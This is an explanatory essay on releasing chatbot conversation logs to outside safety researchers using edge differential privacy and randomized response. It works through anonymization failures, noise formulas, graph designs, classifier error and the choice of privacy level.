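# What edge-level privacy protects when chatbot logs are released under randomized response

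## Chatbot logs, outside researchers and the idea of adding noise

Edge differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn from a published dataset about whether a particular connection exists. Researchers developed it for social networks, where a connection might be a friendship or an exchange of e-mails. One way to meet the guarantee is randomized response, in which the data holder reverses each recorded yes-or-no value with a known probability and publishes the result. No single published value is reliable, but researchers who know the probability can still estimate totals. In principle, AI companies could use this method to share chatbot logs with outside safety researchers.

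Those records, usually called chat logs, contain the user's messages, the system's replies, and any images or files that went with them. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) also lists metadata that companies can keep alongside this content. Metadata about the conversation includes timestamps, the version of the AI system, refusals, breaches of the usage policy, and whether the user flagged a reply or asked for a new one. Companies can also record the user's device, location and account identifier. An account here means one user's identity with the chatbot provider, and a person may have several.

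### What outsiders want to learn, and why they cannot

Outside testers can already show that a chatbot is capable of giving dangerous advice by trying to make it do so, but not how often real users ask for such advice or receive it. A safety researcher might want to know what share of accounts has asked for help with self-harm, how many of those accounts asked again, and how often the system refused. Nicholas frames the case in terms of risk, which the US standards body NIST defines by combining the probability of a harmful event with its magnitude. Without usage data, policymakers have to guess the probability and cannot look into harms that nobody has thought of yet.

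In one of Nicholas's examples, from 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering any election questions after researchers found that leading chatbots often gave false information about US elections. This could prevent misinformation, but it could also block honest attempts to learn about voting. Which effect was larger depends on how many people were asking and what they asked, and only Google could measure that. Even a full log would leave some questions open, because it shows little about the context in which people use a reply. A request for an email chasing an unpaid bill might come from a fraudster or from someone embarrassed to ask a friend for money.

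A few companies hold the data because only the provider and the user have a record of a chatbot conversation, unlike public social media posts, which anyone can collect. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude chatbot, describes the data as "concentrated in a handful of labs" and considers both usual substitutes inadequate. Analyses that the companies publish draw on real usage but often address the company's own questions. Researchers can use public collections of conversations to study any question, but these collections lean towards casual use.

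Companies have reasons besides privacy to withhold chatbot logs. Nicholas mentions reputation, since logs may show customers doing unsavoury things, and trade secrets, since a competitor could use a large number of replies to build a cheaper copy of the product. He wrote that companies at the time gave researchers no access to information about use. That changed slightly in 2026, when Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups studied Claude conversations through aggregated results.

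Social scientists met the same obstacle with phone and messaging records. Hay, Miklau and Jensen (2009), in *Enabling accurate analysis of private network data*, observed that only the institutions that owned the data and the few researchers who had negotiated access were doing such research. Others could not replicate or challenge the results. The problem is worse for AI safety research, because the company that holds the evidence also made the product under study.

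### Why removing names is not enough

The obvious way to protect users is to remove names and other identifying details before publishing the logs. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much the remaining text still reveals about users. They recruited paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through a crowd-work platform. Each volunteer donated a complete ChatGPT history and filled in a survey about themselves, so the researchers could check inferences from the logs against the survey answers.

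They first measured what people disclose openly and found personal information in 34.5% of 1,242,109 messages. Of these flagged messages, a quarter were about work and education, the most common category, followed by habits and lifestyle, then mood and personality. Direct statements of age (about 1.5%) or gender (about 0.3%) were rare. The typical user disclosed something within the first 14% of their history, and disclosures continued at a fairly even rate after that, so removing the opening messages would not help much.

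For the second part, Zaman and Garimella used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to find and remove messages in which users identified themselves, such as "As a 25 year old woman". They also dropped people with ten messages or fewer, which left 1,057 histories. They then asked the same model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, and graded the guesses by F1 score.

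F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right. Of the people the model classified as men, 79% were men. Recall is the share of a group that the model correctly identifies, which was 89% for the men in the study. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.84 for men. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. For women, F1 was 0.61. Weighted F1 averages the groups' scores according to their size, so 697 men at 0.84 and 360 women at 0.61 give 0.76 for gender overall.

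| Weighted F1 | Language model | Feature-based classifier | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The result is strong for country and substantial for gender, but for age the language model hardly improved on the conventional classifier. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so using only the first 5% of the history.

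The errors followed stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella read a sample of 600 of the model's written explanations and found that it treated technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. The model classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It assigned about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis to the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. A filtered log can therefore harm people who fit the stereotypes by exposing them, and harm others by attaching false attributes to them.

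These results may not hold more widely, because the volunteers were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, and one model did all the guessing. Zaman and Garimella also say in their introduction that software removed named entities, but in their methods section they use that software only to audit disclosures. If place names stayed in the histories, some of the score for country may come from them. Inferring that someone is a Brazilian man doesn't identify him, but it does narrow the candidates for anyone who has other information to match against the log.

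Removing the text and keeping only the pattern of who is connected to what does not solve the problem either. Hay and colleagues call replacing names with arbitrary numbers "naive anonymization", and illustrate its weakness with a friendship network of 34 karate club members. Someone with partial knowledge of one member might narrow the candidates to six of the numbered entries. With a little more knowledge, he could pick out the right one and see all of that member's friendships. An unusual combination of topics in a chatbot account could identify its owner in the same way. Deleting some details does not prevent this, because an attacker can still match the remaining ones, which are true. Randomized response makes such matching less reliable by making every published detail uncertain.

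### Warner's survey technique

The statistician Stanley Warner invented randomized response for surveys, because people asked about embarrassing matters often refuse to answer or lie. In *Randomized Response* (1965), he proposed that each respondent spin a pointer out of the interviewer's sight. The pointer would land on group A or group B with known probabilities, and the respondent would say only whether it had landed on his own group. The interviewer would learn only how probable it was that the respondent belonged to each group. Warner noted that the method would have the same statistical properties if the respondent simply made a statement about his group that was true with a known probability and false otherwise.

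Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have ever asked a chatbot for help with self-harm, and 100 of them have. In the simpler version, each person tosses two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads gives the false answer, and everyone else tells the truth. The probability of a false answer, called the flip probability and written π, is one quarter here.

On average 75 of the 100 who have asked say yes. So do 225 of the 900 who have not. The researcher sees 300 yeses, or 30%, which is three times the true figure. But she knows how the coins work. If s is the true share, the expected share of yeses is

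s(1 − π) + (1 − s)π

and solving for s gives

s = (share of yeses − π) ÷ (1 − 2π).

Here that is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 10%, the true share. An estimate that accounts for the known flip probability in this way is called a corrected estimate. A yes from any one person still reveals little about that person. Only 75 of the 300 yeses are true, so a yes raises the chance that the respondent has asked about self-harm from 10% to 25%. At π = ½ the answers would carry no information, and at π = 0 the survey would be an ordinary one.

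Adding noise means that a survey needs a larger sample to be equally precise. Warner calculated that with this flip probability, and a trait that half the population has, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest answers. The ratio is higher for rarer traits. His formula gives a sample about nine times as large when one person in ten has the trait. This matters for safety research because the behaviour of interest is usually rare.

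Warner argued that the added noise could be worth accepting, because lies bias an ordinary survey and a larger sample does not remove that bias. In one of his examples, 60% of the population belongs to group A, and a tenth of group B falsely claims to belong to it. With 1,000 respondents, randomized response has a smaller mean squared error (a measure that counts both bias and random scatter) than direct questioning if the method has people tell the truth 70% of the time. If it has them do so only 60% of the time, its error is more than three times that of direct questioning. Half a century later, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications of the technique.

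Warner's main benefit, fewer evasive answers, does not carry over to chatbot logs, because users were not answering a survey when they typed. The protection also begins later. Warner's respondents hid the truth from the interviewer, whereas a chatbot company already has the true records and would randomize them itself before passing them on. The noise would protect users from the researchers and anyone else who obtained the release, but not from the company. Releasing noisy logs might, however, give researchers data they would otherwise not see.

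### Differential privacy and ε

Warner could say how often an answer was false, but his paper had no general measure of how much privacy a release leaves. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is such a measure. It requires a release procedure to produce any given output with nearly the same probability from either of two neighbouring datasets, which are datasets that are identical except for one item. Hay and colleagues explain it with an opinion poll. Someone who worries about taking part can reason that the pollster would have been almost as likely to publish any given result without her answer.

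Written as a formula, a randomized procedure M satisfies differential privacy with privacy loss ε if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come from the randomness in the procedure, such as the coin tosses, and e is a constant, about 2.718. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0, the two probabilities must be equal, so no one can learn anything about the item from the output. They can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 with ε = 0.1, 2.7 with ε = 1, and 148 with ε = 5.

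The same factor limits how far a release can shift the odds between two neighbouring datasets. The two-coin survey has an ε of about 1.1, or a factor of 3, since a yes is three times as likely from someone for whom it is true. If the odds that a respondent had asked about self-harm were 1 to 9 before the release, they can therefore rise to 3 to 9 at most, which is the 25% found above. Unlike the protection from deleting names, this limit does not depend on guessing what an attacker already knows, and it holds even against someone who knows every other entry in the data. The limits can also be added across releases, so two releases from the same data, each with ε = 1, have a combined privacy loss of at most 2.

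### Graphs, nodes and edges

What the guarantee protects depends on what counts as one item. In a table with one row per person, the natural item is the row. Researchers store data about connections as a graph instead. A graph consists of nodes, which are the things being connected, and edges, which are the recorded connections between two nodes. In the karate club, the nodes are members and the edges are friendships.

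For a chatbot log, the nodes could be accounts, conversations and labels. A label is a yes-or-no property that someone assigns to a conversation or an account, such as "asked for help with self-harm". If an account has that label, an edge connects the two. Every pair that could be connected is a possible edge. Three accounts and two labels make six possible edges, so six yes-or-no values describe the whole graph. Randomized response must apply the coins to all six, including the absent edges, because otherwise every edge in the release would be a true one.

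Edge differential privacy is differential privacy in which neighbouring datasets are graphs that differ in one edge. *Private Graph Data Release*, a survey by Li, Purcell and colleagues (2021), traces the formal definition to *Accurate Estimation of the Degree Distribution of Private Networks* by Hay, Li and colleagues (2009). The underlying idea is slightly older. *Privacy utility trade offs for parameter estimation* (2026) credits the framework to Kobbi Nissim and colleagues, whose work on noisy graph statistics appeared in 2007.

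The 2009 work also defined a stricter version, node differential privacy, in which neighbouring graphs differ by one node and all its edges. If the node is a user, this protects everything that user contributed, a guarantee generally called user-level privacy. It requires more noise than edge-level privacy. Li and colleagues give a small graph in which removing one edge changes the sorted list of the nodes' edge counts by 2 in total, while removing one node changes it by 6, and the noise has to cover the larger change. Edge-level privacy needs less noise because it protects less. It can hide each of a person's connections and still reveal roughly how many there are, as Hay and colleagues point out in their chapter on network data. An account's link to the self-harm label might be well hidden while the release reveals that the account has an unusually large number of labels.

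### Noise on each record or on totals

A company could also keep the graph private and publish only noisy totals. In this approach, called central noise, someone with access to the true data counts the accounts that carry a label, adds a random number to the count and releases the sum. Any single count is far more accurate than under randomized response, because one edge can change the count by only 1 and the noise only has to hide a change of that size.

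In the survey of 1,000 people, the standard method for totals, which draws noise from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, would put the published count within about 3 of the true 100 in 95% of cases at an ε of 1.1. At the same ε, the corrected estimate from randomized response would fall within about 54 equally often. Randomized response is less accurate because it has to hide every record separately, and the errors accumulate when a researcher adds the records together.

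Karwa, Krivitsky and Slavković (2015), in *Sharing Social Network Data*, nonetheless chose to put the noise on each possible edge, mainly because whoever selects the totals also decides which questions researchers can answer. If the company publishes only a count for each label, nobody outside can find out whether two labels tend to occur in the same accounts. A noisy graph lets researchers study questions its publisher never anticipated, without returning to the company each time and using up more of the privacy allowance. Karwa and colleagues add that noisy totals are often hard to use for fitting statistical models, and that working out the right amount of noise for a complicated statistic can be computationally impractical. Their argument applies directly to Anthropic's complaint that published analyses tend to answer the company's questions. It is much weaker when researchers want only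 a few counts that can be specified in advance.

Randomly altered graphs have also worked poorly for some purposes. Hay and colleagues report an experiment in which rewiring 10% of a network's edges changed some important measures of its structure by about a third. Measures that depend on chains of connections are distorted most, since one false edge can create many false paths. Simple counts are distorted less, and researchers can remove their bias by correcting for the known flip probability. Many safety questions about chatbots can be answered with counts of this kind.

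This method is still only a proposal for chatbot logs, and no chatbot company appears to have released its logs under randomized response. Nicholas names differential privacy among the techniques that might make direct sharing safer, but does not work out a design. Karwa and colleagues tried their version on e-mails among 158 employees of the energy company Enron, friendships among Scottish schoolchildren and working ties between partners in a law firm. In all three cases, the data already contained the connections, and the researchers assumed that facts about individuals were safe to publish. In a chatbot log, however, most facts about an account are as sensitive as its connections, and someone at the company has to decide which connections to extract from the text.

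## Deciding what the released data should record

Randomized response works on yes-or-no values, but a chatbot log is text, so a company has to decide which facts to extract from the conversations before it adds noise. That decision determines which questions researchers can ask and which facts about users the noise can hide.

### Adding noise to the text itself

A yes-or-no answer has one alternative. A message has an enormous number, and to hide it completely a company would have to make every other message a plausible source of whatever it publishes. A version of randomized response exists for values with more than two options. It keeps the true value with probability

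e^ε ÷ (k − 1 + e^ε),

where k is the number of options, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At the privacy level of the two-coin survey, where e^ε is 3, a yes-or-no answer survives three times out of four. A character from the 94 letters, digits and symbols of ordinary English typing survives 3 times in 96, or about 3% of the time, so the message becomes gibberish.

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, ran this method on medical records with much weaker privacy, then asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, to restore the original text. With ε = 5.5 for each character, the model restored 70% of ordinary words and 18% of names, addresses and other identifying words. With ε = 7, it restored 92% and 74%. Losses add up across characters, so even 5.5 means an ε of 33 for a six-letter word. The researchers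 wanted the ordinary words restored so that people could use a chatbot without giving away names. In a log of sensitive conversations, however, the secret may be an ordinary word such as "overdose", which is easier to restore than an unusual surname.

Other methods swap whole words. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) tested SanText, which uses word frequencies to pick out the most sensitive words and replaces them at random, favouring words with similar meanings. They applied it to Yelp reviews by ten frequent reviewers and trained a text classifier to identify each review's author. The classifier was right for 95% of the original reviews. Its accuracy fell to 43% with an average ε of 1 per word, which adds up to 208 per review. But an attacker who knows the method can apply it to the training reviews too, which raised accuracy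 to 83%.

The noise also removed much of what made the reviews useful. A classifier trained on the noisy reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable ones scored 93%, about what it would get by calling every review favourable. SanText protected authors better in a test on e-mails by 28 Enron employees. The informed attacker named 16.5% of authors correctly, compared with 38% on the original e-mails.

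Some of the weakness comes from altering the text one word at a time. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum point out in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) that the output always has as many words as the input, so the guarantee applies only between texts of the same length. The output also keeps the word order, which preserves much of the writer's style.

The ε of such methods is also hard to interpret. SanText's guarantee lets the odds shift further between words that differ more in meaning, so its ε does not have the same meaning as the ε for a yes-or-no answer. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of rewriting text and found very different levels of protection at the same stated ε. At ε = 1,000, one method returned almost word for word a user's plea not to share their name, while another produced an unrelated string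 of words.

A company could instead train a language model on the logs, adding noise during training, and release conversations that the model generates. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A False Sense of Privacy* with GPT-2, a small, old model, and WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They scored how well the generated conversations preserved the mix of topics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is as far off as an even spread across all topics. The score was 0.63 without noise and −0.46 at ε = 3. Text like this couldn't be used to estimate how common a topic is, though a newer model might do better.

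To measure how common something is, researchers need only a yes-or-no answer for each account or conversation, not the text. A company can work out those answers from the true text, add noise to them and keep the text to itself. It can arrange the answers in at least three kinds of graph.

### Accounts joined to labels

In this design, an edge between an account and a label means that at least one of the account's conversations received that label. Suppose a company releases such a graph for 10,000 accounts and 200 labels. There are 2,000,000 possible edges, and the company flips each one with the same known probability. If accounts have four labels on average, 40,000 edges, or 2% of those possible, are true edges, and each label belongs to 200 accounts on average.

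The graph records whether something ever happened, not how often, so a user's ten conversations about self-harm produce a single edge. This makes repeated use easier to protect. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) develops a similar idea for text, making it hard to discover whether a user has ever said a particular word, even one the user repeats constantly.

Researchers can use this graph to estimate what share of accounts has asked for help with self-harm, or whether those accounts tend to have other labels. It also suits behaviour that shows up only over a long history. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) studied 48,495 conversations from 82 American adults, about 590 each, and found some patterns consistent with relying on chatbots too much. A single conversation would rarely show such a pattern, but a label on the account could record it.

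The graph omits the number, order and timing of conversations, as well as their wording. If an account has the labels "asked for help with self-harm" and "received a refusal", the refusal may have come months later and concerned something else. The company could add a more specific label, such as "asked about self-harm again after a refusal", but it would have to think of that label before the release. Karwa and colleagues favoured noisy graphs because researchers could then ask questions that the publisher had not anticipated. With chatbot logs, researchers can ask such questions only by combining labels that the company has already chosen.

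### Conversations joined to labels

Making each conversation a node keeps the request and the response together. Researchers can then estimate how often the system refused in conversations about self-harm, and compare the rate between versions of the system if the company records the version. The estimate is still imperfect, because one conversation can contain several requests and the refusal may concern one that isn't about self-harm. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared by public link, and those from ChatGPT and Claude typically contained two separate requests.

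Labelling single messages would separate the requests but lose their context. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) used simple keyword rules to look for requirements such as a budget, a place or a correction. In 50% of 670 commercial conversations and 45% of 7,463 from a public research collection, the user had stated a requirement earlier that was missing from the last message. Tannenbaum works for a company that studies AI search, and his rules do not cover safety topics. But the same problem would arise if a user gave her age as 14 in her first message and asked about extreme diets in her fifth, because a classifier that saw only the fifth message would miss the age that made it worrying.

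The main drawback of this design is that the released data does not record which conversations came from the same person. Researchers cannot tell whether a hundred conversations about self-harm came from a hundred people or from one. Hiding a single edge also does little to protect someone who has dozens. The company could attach an account number to each conversation so that researchers could count people, but this would also publish exactly how many conversations each account had.

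### Accounts joined to accounts

An edge can also mean that one account opened a chat shared by another, or that two accounts submitted the same long prompt. Researchers could use such a graph to study how jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules) spread among users, or whether a group of accounts might be working together on fraud. Of the three designs, this is the closest to the e-mail and friendship networks that Karwa and colleagues studied. But without the text, researchers cannot tell a jailbreak from a popular recipe prompt, or see whether one user copied another or both copied a website.

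With ten thousand accounts, the graph also has 49,995,000 possible pairs, 25 times as many as the graph of accounts and labels. If 100 people paste the same prompt from a forum, they create 4,950 edges between them. False edges among the other pairs would badly distort the chains of contact that a study of how prompts spread depends on.

For copied prompts, it is simpler for the company to make the prompt a label and join the 100 accounts to it with 100 edges. The data still shows that they all used the prompt, and the company can describe it in the label's name. A graph of accounts alone is worth its extra size mainly when contact between the accounts matters, as with shared chats. An edge recording that contact concerns two people, and Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025), in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, ask whose secret it is. One person may not mind disclosing the contact while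 the other does.

### When the labels are wrong

A company with millions of conversations has to label them with classifiers, and different classifiers give different results. Yan and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors on their collection, each with its own threshold. One flagged 4.1% of user messages and the other 2.9%. They also had a language model identify what users wanted and judge whether the chatbot had provided it. When they checked 100 conversations by hand, the model had correctly identified 85.1% of the requests and correctly judged 92.5% of those, so it was right at both steps for about 79% of requests.

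Correcting for the known flip probability does not remove the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accounts really have asked for help with self-harm. The classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,900 accounts, so the company records 189 edges. Even a perfect correction for the noise would give 189, almost twice the real number. A "true edge" is therefore only an edge that the company recorded before adding noise.

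If people at the company check a sample of accounts by hand, they can estimate the share of real cases that the classifier finds, h, and the share of other accounts that it wrongly labels, f. Researchers can then calculate

real share = (recorded share − f) ÷ (h − f).

Here that is (0.0189 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 1%, which is correct. For rare labels, the result depends heavily on f. If the hand check gave an f of 1.5% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall from 100 accounts to 44.

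Mistakes also accumulate when a label on one conversation is enough to label the whole account. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of conversations, and its mistakes are independent, an innocent account with 50 conversations has a 39% chance of being labelled. An innocent account with 590 conversations, the average per participant in the study by Fang and colleagues, is almost certain to be labelled. Heavy users would then look dangerous just because they use the chatbot a lot. Requiring two labelled conversations would reduce the 39% to 9%, but would miss everyone who asked only once.

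### What noise on the edges leaves exposed

Randomized response flips edges but leaves the nodes unchanged. Hehir and colleagues explain that the original definition of edge differential privacy also let neighbouring graphs differ by one node that has no edges. Many later versions keep the list of nodes fixed, so they do not protect a node's presence. In all three designs, anyone who obtains the release sees the exact number of accounts or conversations and any information the company attaches to them.

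The release also exposes the label names. This is harmless if the company writes the list in advance, but risky if it derives labels from the conversations, because an unusual label could describe a single user's situation. Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing Claude conversations, generates descriptions from the conversations. *Urania* (2025) quotes Clio's developers as saying that such rich descriptions make formal guarantees like differential privacy difficult to apply.

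Companies might also want to publish attributes of each account, such as its country or subscription plan. Karwa and colleagues assume that such attributes are already public or that a separate mechanism protects them. This was reasonable for Enron, since an employee's department and position could appear on the company's website, in regulatory disclosures or on an online profile. Chatbot users' attributes are not listed in comparable public sources. A country column would give the correct country for every user. Zaman and Garimella's language model could often infer a user's country, but it made mistakes and needed the text, which these graphs leave out.

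Attributes also help an attacker find a particular person's row. Forty countries, three plans and 24 possible months of joining make 2,880 combinations, so 10,000 accounts would average fewer than four per combination. Someone who knows that a colleague in Portugal bought the paid plan in March might find only one matching row. Each label in that row would still be noisy, and the guarantee for each edge would still hold. But the attacker would know which row was the colleague's, and could combine its 200 noisy labels to draw inferences about that person.

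Exact times are even more revealing. Yan and colleagues could read the time of each message from shared ChatGPT pages. If a company released a graph of conversations with times and account numbers, anyone could match a shared page to its node by time, then find the same user's private conversations by account number. Some users may not realize they have made a page public. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) mentions that in August 2025 researchers found Google listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by accident, some containing passport numbers and medical records.

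The safest choice is to leave attributes out and give accounts random numbers. If researchers need to compare countries, the company can randomize the country with the formula for values with many options, but this adds to the privacy loss. With 40 countries and e^ε = 3, the released country is the true one only 7% of the time. If the countries are grouped into four regions, the released region is correct 50% of the time, but researchers can no longer compare individual countries.

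Being in the dataset can itself be sensitive. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) describes people who hid from their partners that a chatbot had written their love messages, or from colleagues that it had written their work e-mails. In the survey of privacy norms, 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Fang and colleagues found that people may hesitate to share their chats even when researchers promise to remove identifying details and keep none of the data.

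How much membership reveals depends on how the company chooses the accounts. In a random sample from a popular service, it reveals little more than that someone has an account. But if the company releases the 10,000 accounts that a safety filter flagged for self-harm, membership reveals that flag, and noise on the edges cannot hide it. Dropping accounts without labels causes a milder form of this problem, because it reveals that every remaining account has at least one label. The company should therefore sample at random from all accounts and not drop those without labels.

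## Applying randomized response and setting the noise

Once a company has sampled its accounts and chosen its labels, it has a table of yes-or-no values, with a row for each account and a column for each label. *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2012) describes randomized response on this kind of table. Karwa and colleagues wrote a more general version for graphs, in which edges and non-edges (possible edges that are absent) can have different flip probabilities.

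### The algorithm and its proof

The company picks two probabilities, p and q, and makes an independent random draw for every possible edge. If the edge exists, the company keeps it with probability p and otherwise releases a non-edge. If the edge does not exist, the company keeps the non-edge with probability q and otherwise releases a false edge. In the two-coin survey, p and q are both three quarters.

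The privacy loss depends on how strongly a released value points to the truth. A released edge has probability p if the edge exists and 1 − q if it does not. A released non-edge has probability 1 − p if the edge exists and q if it does not. Taking these ratios in both directions gives

ε = ln max{ p/(1 − q), (1 − q)/p, q/(1 − p), (1 − p)/q },

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.6. A released edge is then 2.25 times as likely if the edge exists, but a released non-edge is 6 times as likely if it does not. The larger ratio counts, so ε is ln 6, or about 1.8.

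To prove the guarantee, take two graphs, x and x′, that are identical except that one account has the self-harm label in x and lacks it in x′. Let y be any graph the company might release. Because the draws are independent, the probability of getting y from x is a product with one factor for each possible edge. With 10,000 accounts and 200 labels, that makes 2,000,000 factors. The product for x′ has the same factors except the one for the self-harm edge, so when we divide one product by the other, the remaining 1,999,999 cancel:

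Pr[y from x] ÷ Pr[y from x′] = p/(1 − q) if y contains the edge, or (1 − p)/q if it does not.

Swapping x and x′ gives the other two ratios in the formula, so the result never exceeds e^ε. Differential privacy is defined over sets of outputs, but a bound that holds for every graph also holds when the probabilities are summed over any set of graphs.

### Why p and q should be equal

Many pairs of p and q have the same ε. Karwa and colleagues look for the pair that brings both as close to 1 as possible, so that released values are usually true. For a useful release, a given ε requires

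p ≤ e^ε(1 − q) and q ≤ e^ε(1 − p).

Adding the two conditions and rearranging gives

p + q ≤ 2e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The sum reaches this limit only when both conditions are equalities, which happens at

p = q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

There is then a single flip probability, π = 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 3 it is 4.7%.

When 98% of the possible edges are absent and 40,000 are present, a π of 4.7% creates about 93,000 false edges. Raising q to 0.99 would reduce them to about 20,000, but at ε = 3 it would force p down to 0.20, so only 8,000 of the true edges would survive. For a label that 200 accounts have, the typical error of the corrected estimate (one standard deviation) would rise from 23 accounts to 60. A released edge would be no more likely to be real, because the ratio p/(1 − q) is the same in both cases.

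A researcher with the equal-probability release can produce the other release by randomly deleting 79% of the released edges. *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014) makes the general point that anyone with the output of randomized response can simulate the output of any other mechanism with the same ε. Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016), in *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, proved that equal probabilities give the estimate with the smallest variance, however rare or common the trait is. Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy*, extended the result to every measure of usefulness that further scrambling of the data cannot improve.

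### Publishing the flip probability

The company can publish π without weakening the guarantee, because the proof requires only that outsiders not know which edges the company flipped, not that p and q are secret. Researchers need π to interpret the data. At ε = 3, the release contains about 131,000 edges. Without π, researchers couldn't tell whether that meant 40,000 true edges with a π of 4.7% or 131,000 true edges with no noise.

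Analysing the released graph causes no further privacy loss, however many researchers use it or questions they ask. The guarantee already covers every set of graphs that could be released, including the set that would produce any given result. This property, called post-processing, holds only if the analysis does not use the true data again. If the company uses the true data to correct some of the errors or release a second noisy copy, it adds to the privacy loss.

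The company could clean up the noisy graph before releasing it, for example by deleting combinations of labels that look impossible. This would not weaken the privacy protection if it used only the noisy data, but it would change the error rates that researchers need to correct for. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar choice at Facebook, which released noisy counts of how users had interacted with web links. Facebook left negative counts unchanged because raising them to zero would have biased researchers' estimates.

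### What a released edge means for one person

The choice of ε has a large effect on how believable the released edges are. For 10,000 accounts, 200 labels and 40,000 true edges, the expected results are:

| ε | Flip probability | True edges kept | False edges added | Chance that a released edge is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29,200 | 527,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 35,200 | 234,000 | 13% |
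| 3 | 4.7% | 38,100 | 93,000 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 39,700 | 13,100 | 75% |

An account with four labels would appear with about 13 at ε = 3, and with about 56 at ε = 1.

The last column is an average over all labels, and the chance for a particular label depends on how common it is. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accounts have asked for help with self-harm. At ε = 3, the release would show this label on about 95 of them and on 470 others. A user whose account is among the 565 could truthfully say that five out of six such labels are false. At ε = 1, 97 out of 100 would be false. This deniability depends on readers understanding the noise. An employer who took the release at face value would believe that all 565 users had asked for help with self-harm, and would be wrong about 470 of them.

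Deniability is also weaker against someone who already has suspicions. A released edge multiplies the odds by e^ε, which is about 20 at ε = 3. For a random account, that raises the chance of a self-harm request from 1% to 17%. But an employer who already put the chance at 50% would raise it to 95%, or to 73% at ε = 1. If the release contained no edge, the employer's estimate would fall to 5% at ε = 3 or 27% at ε = 1. These figures use only one edge, and other labels on the same account may add to the evidence.

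Kifer and colleagues give a reason to doubt that ε = 3 offers much protection. At ε = 1, a test that tries to detect someone's data with a 5% false-alarm rate can succeed at most about 14% of the time. At ε = 3, that limit rises to 100%. Randomized response comes close to this limit. An attacker who believed every edge released at ε = 3 would detect 95% of the true edges, with false alarms on slightly under 5% of the non-edges. Slides from NIST give the traditional rule of thumb as an ε of 1 or less.

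Low values of ε can make the data useless. Karwa, Slavković and Krivitsky warned of this in *Differentially Private Exponential Random Graphs* (2014), an earlier version of their work, and wrote that the right value of ε remained an open question. With 10,000 accounts and ε = 1, the estimated count for one label is typically off by about 96 accounts, almost as many as the 100 that have asked about self-harm.

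A larger sample reduces the error relative to the count. With a million accounts, the typical error would be about 960, or roughly 10% of the 10,000 accounts with the label. For rare labels, a company that can use a larger sample should therefore consider doing so before raising ε, although this also puts more people's data in the release.

### Different noise for different labels

Some labels need less protection than others. Few people would mind a researcher learning that they had asked for a recipe. Karwa and colleagues therefore let the company divide the nodes into groups and set a separate ε for each pair of groups. In their Enron test, they used ε = 3 for e-mail links within the legal department and ε = 6 for all other links.

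In a graph of accounts and labels, the simplest approach is to set ε by label. Suppose 20 of the 200 labels are sensitive, and each belongs to 1% of accounts on average. If the company uses ε = 1 for these and ε = 3 for the rest, it adds about 137,000 false edges, compared with 527,000 if it uses ε = 1 throughout. Less than 3% of the released edges to sensitive labels would still be true.

By the standard definition, however, the whole release has an ε of 3, because the guarantee must hold for every edge, including the least protected one. Karwa and colleagues complain that this figure does not reflect the extra protection given to more sensitive labels. To claim an overall ε of 1, a company would have to protect recipes as strongly as self-harm. But the proof also works for each label separately, so two graphs that differ only in one self-harm edge satisfy the bound with ε = 1. The company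 can publish the ε for each label alongside the overall figure, and users would learn more from these than from the maximum alone.

Researchers need to know the noise levels, so the levels must depend only on public information. If a company added extra noise to children's accounts, for instance, the published noise levels would show which accounts belonged to children. Setting ε by label avoids this, as long as the company bases each label's ε on what the label means and not on how many accounts have it.

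A weakly protected label can also reveal a strongly protected one. If nearly everyone who asks for a crisis hotline has also asked about self-harm, putting less noise on the hotline label weakens the protection of the self-harm label.

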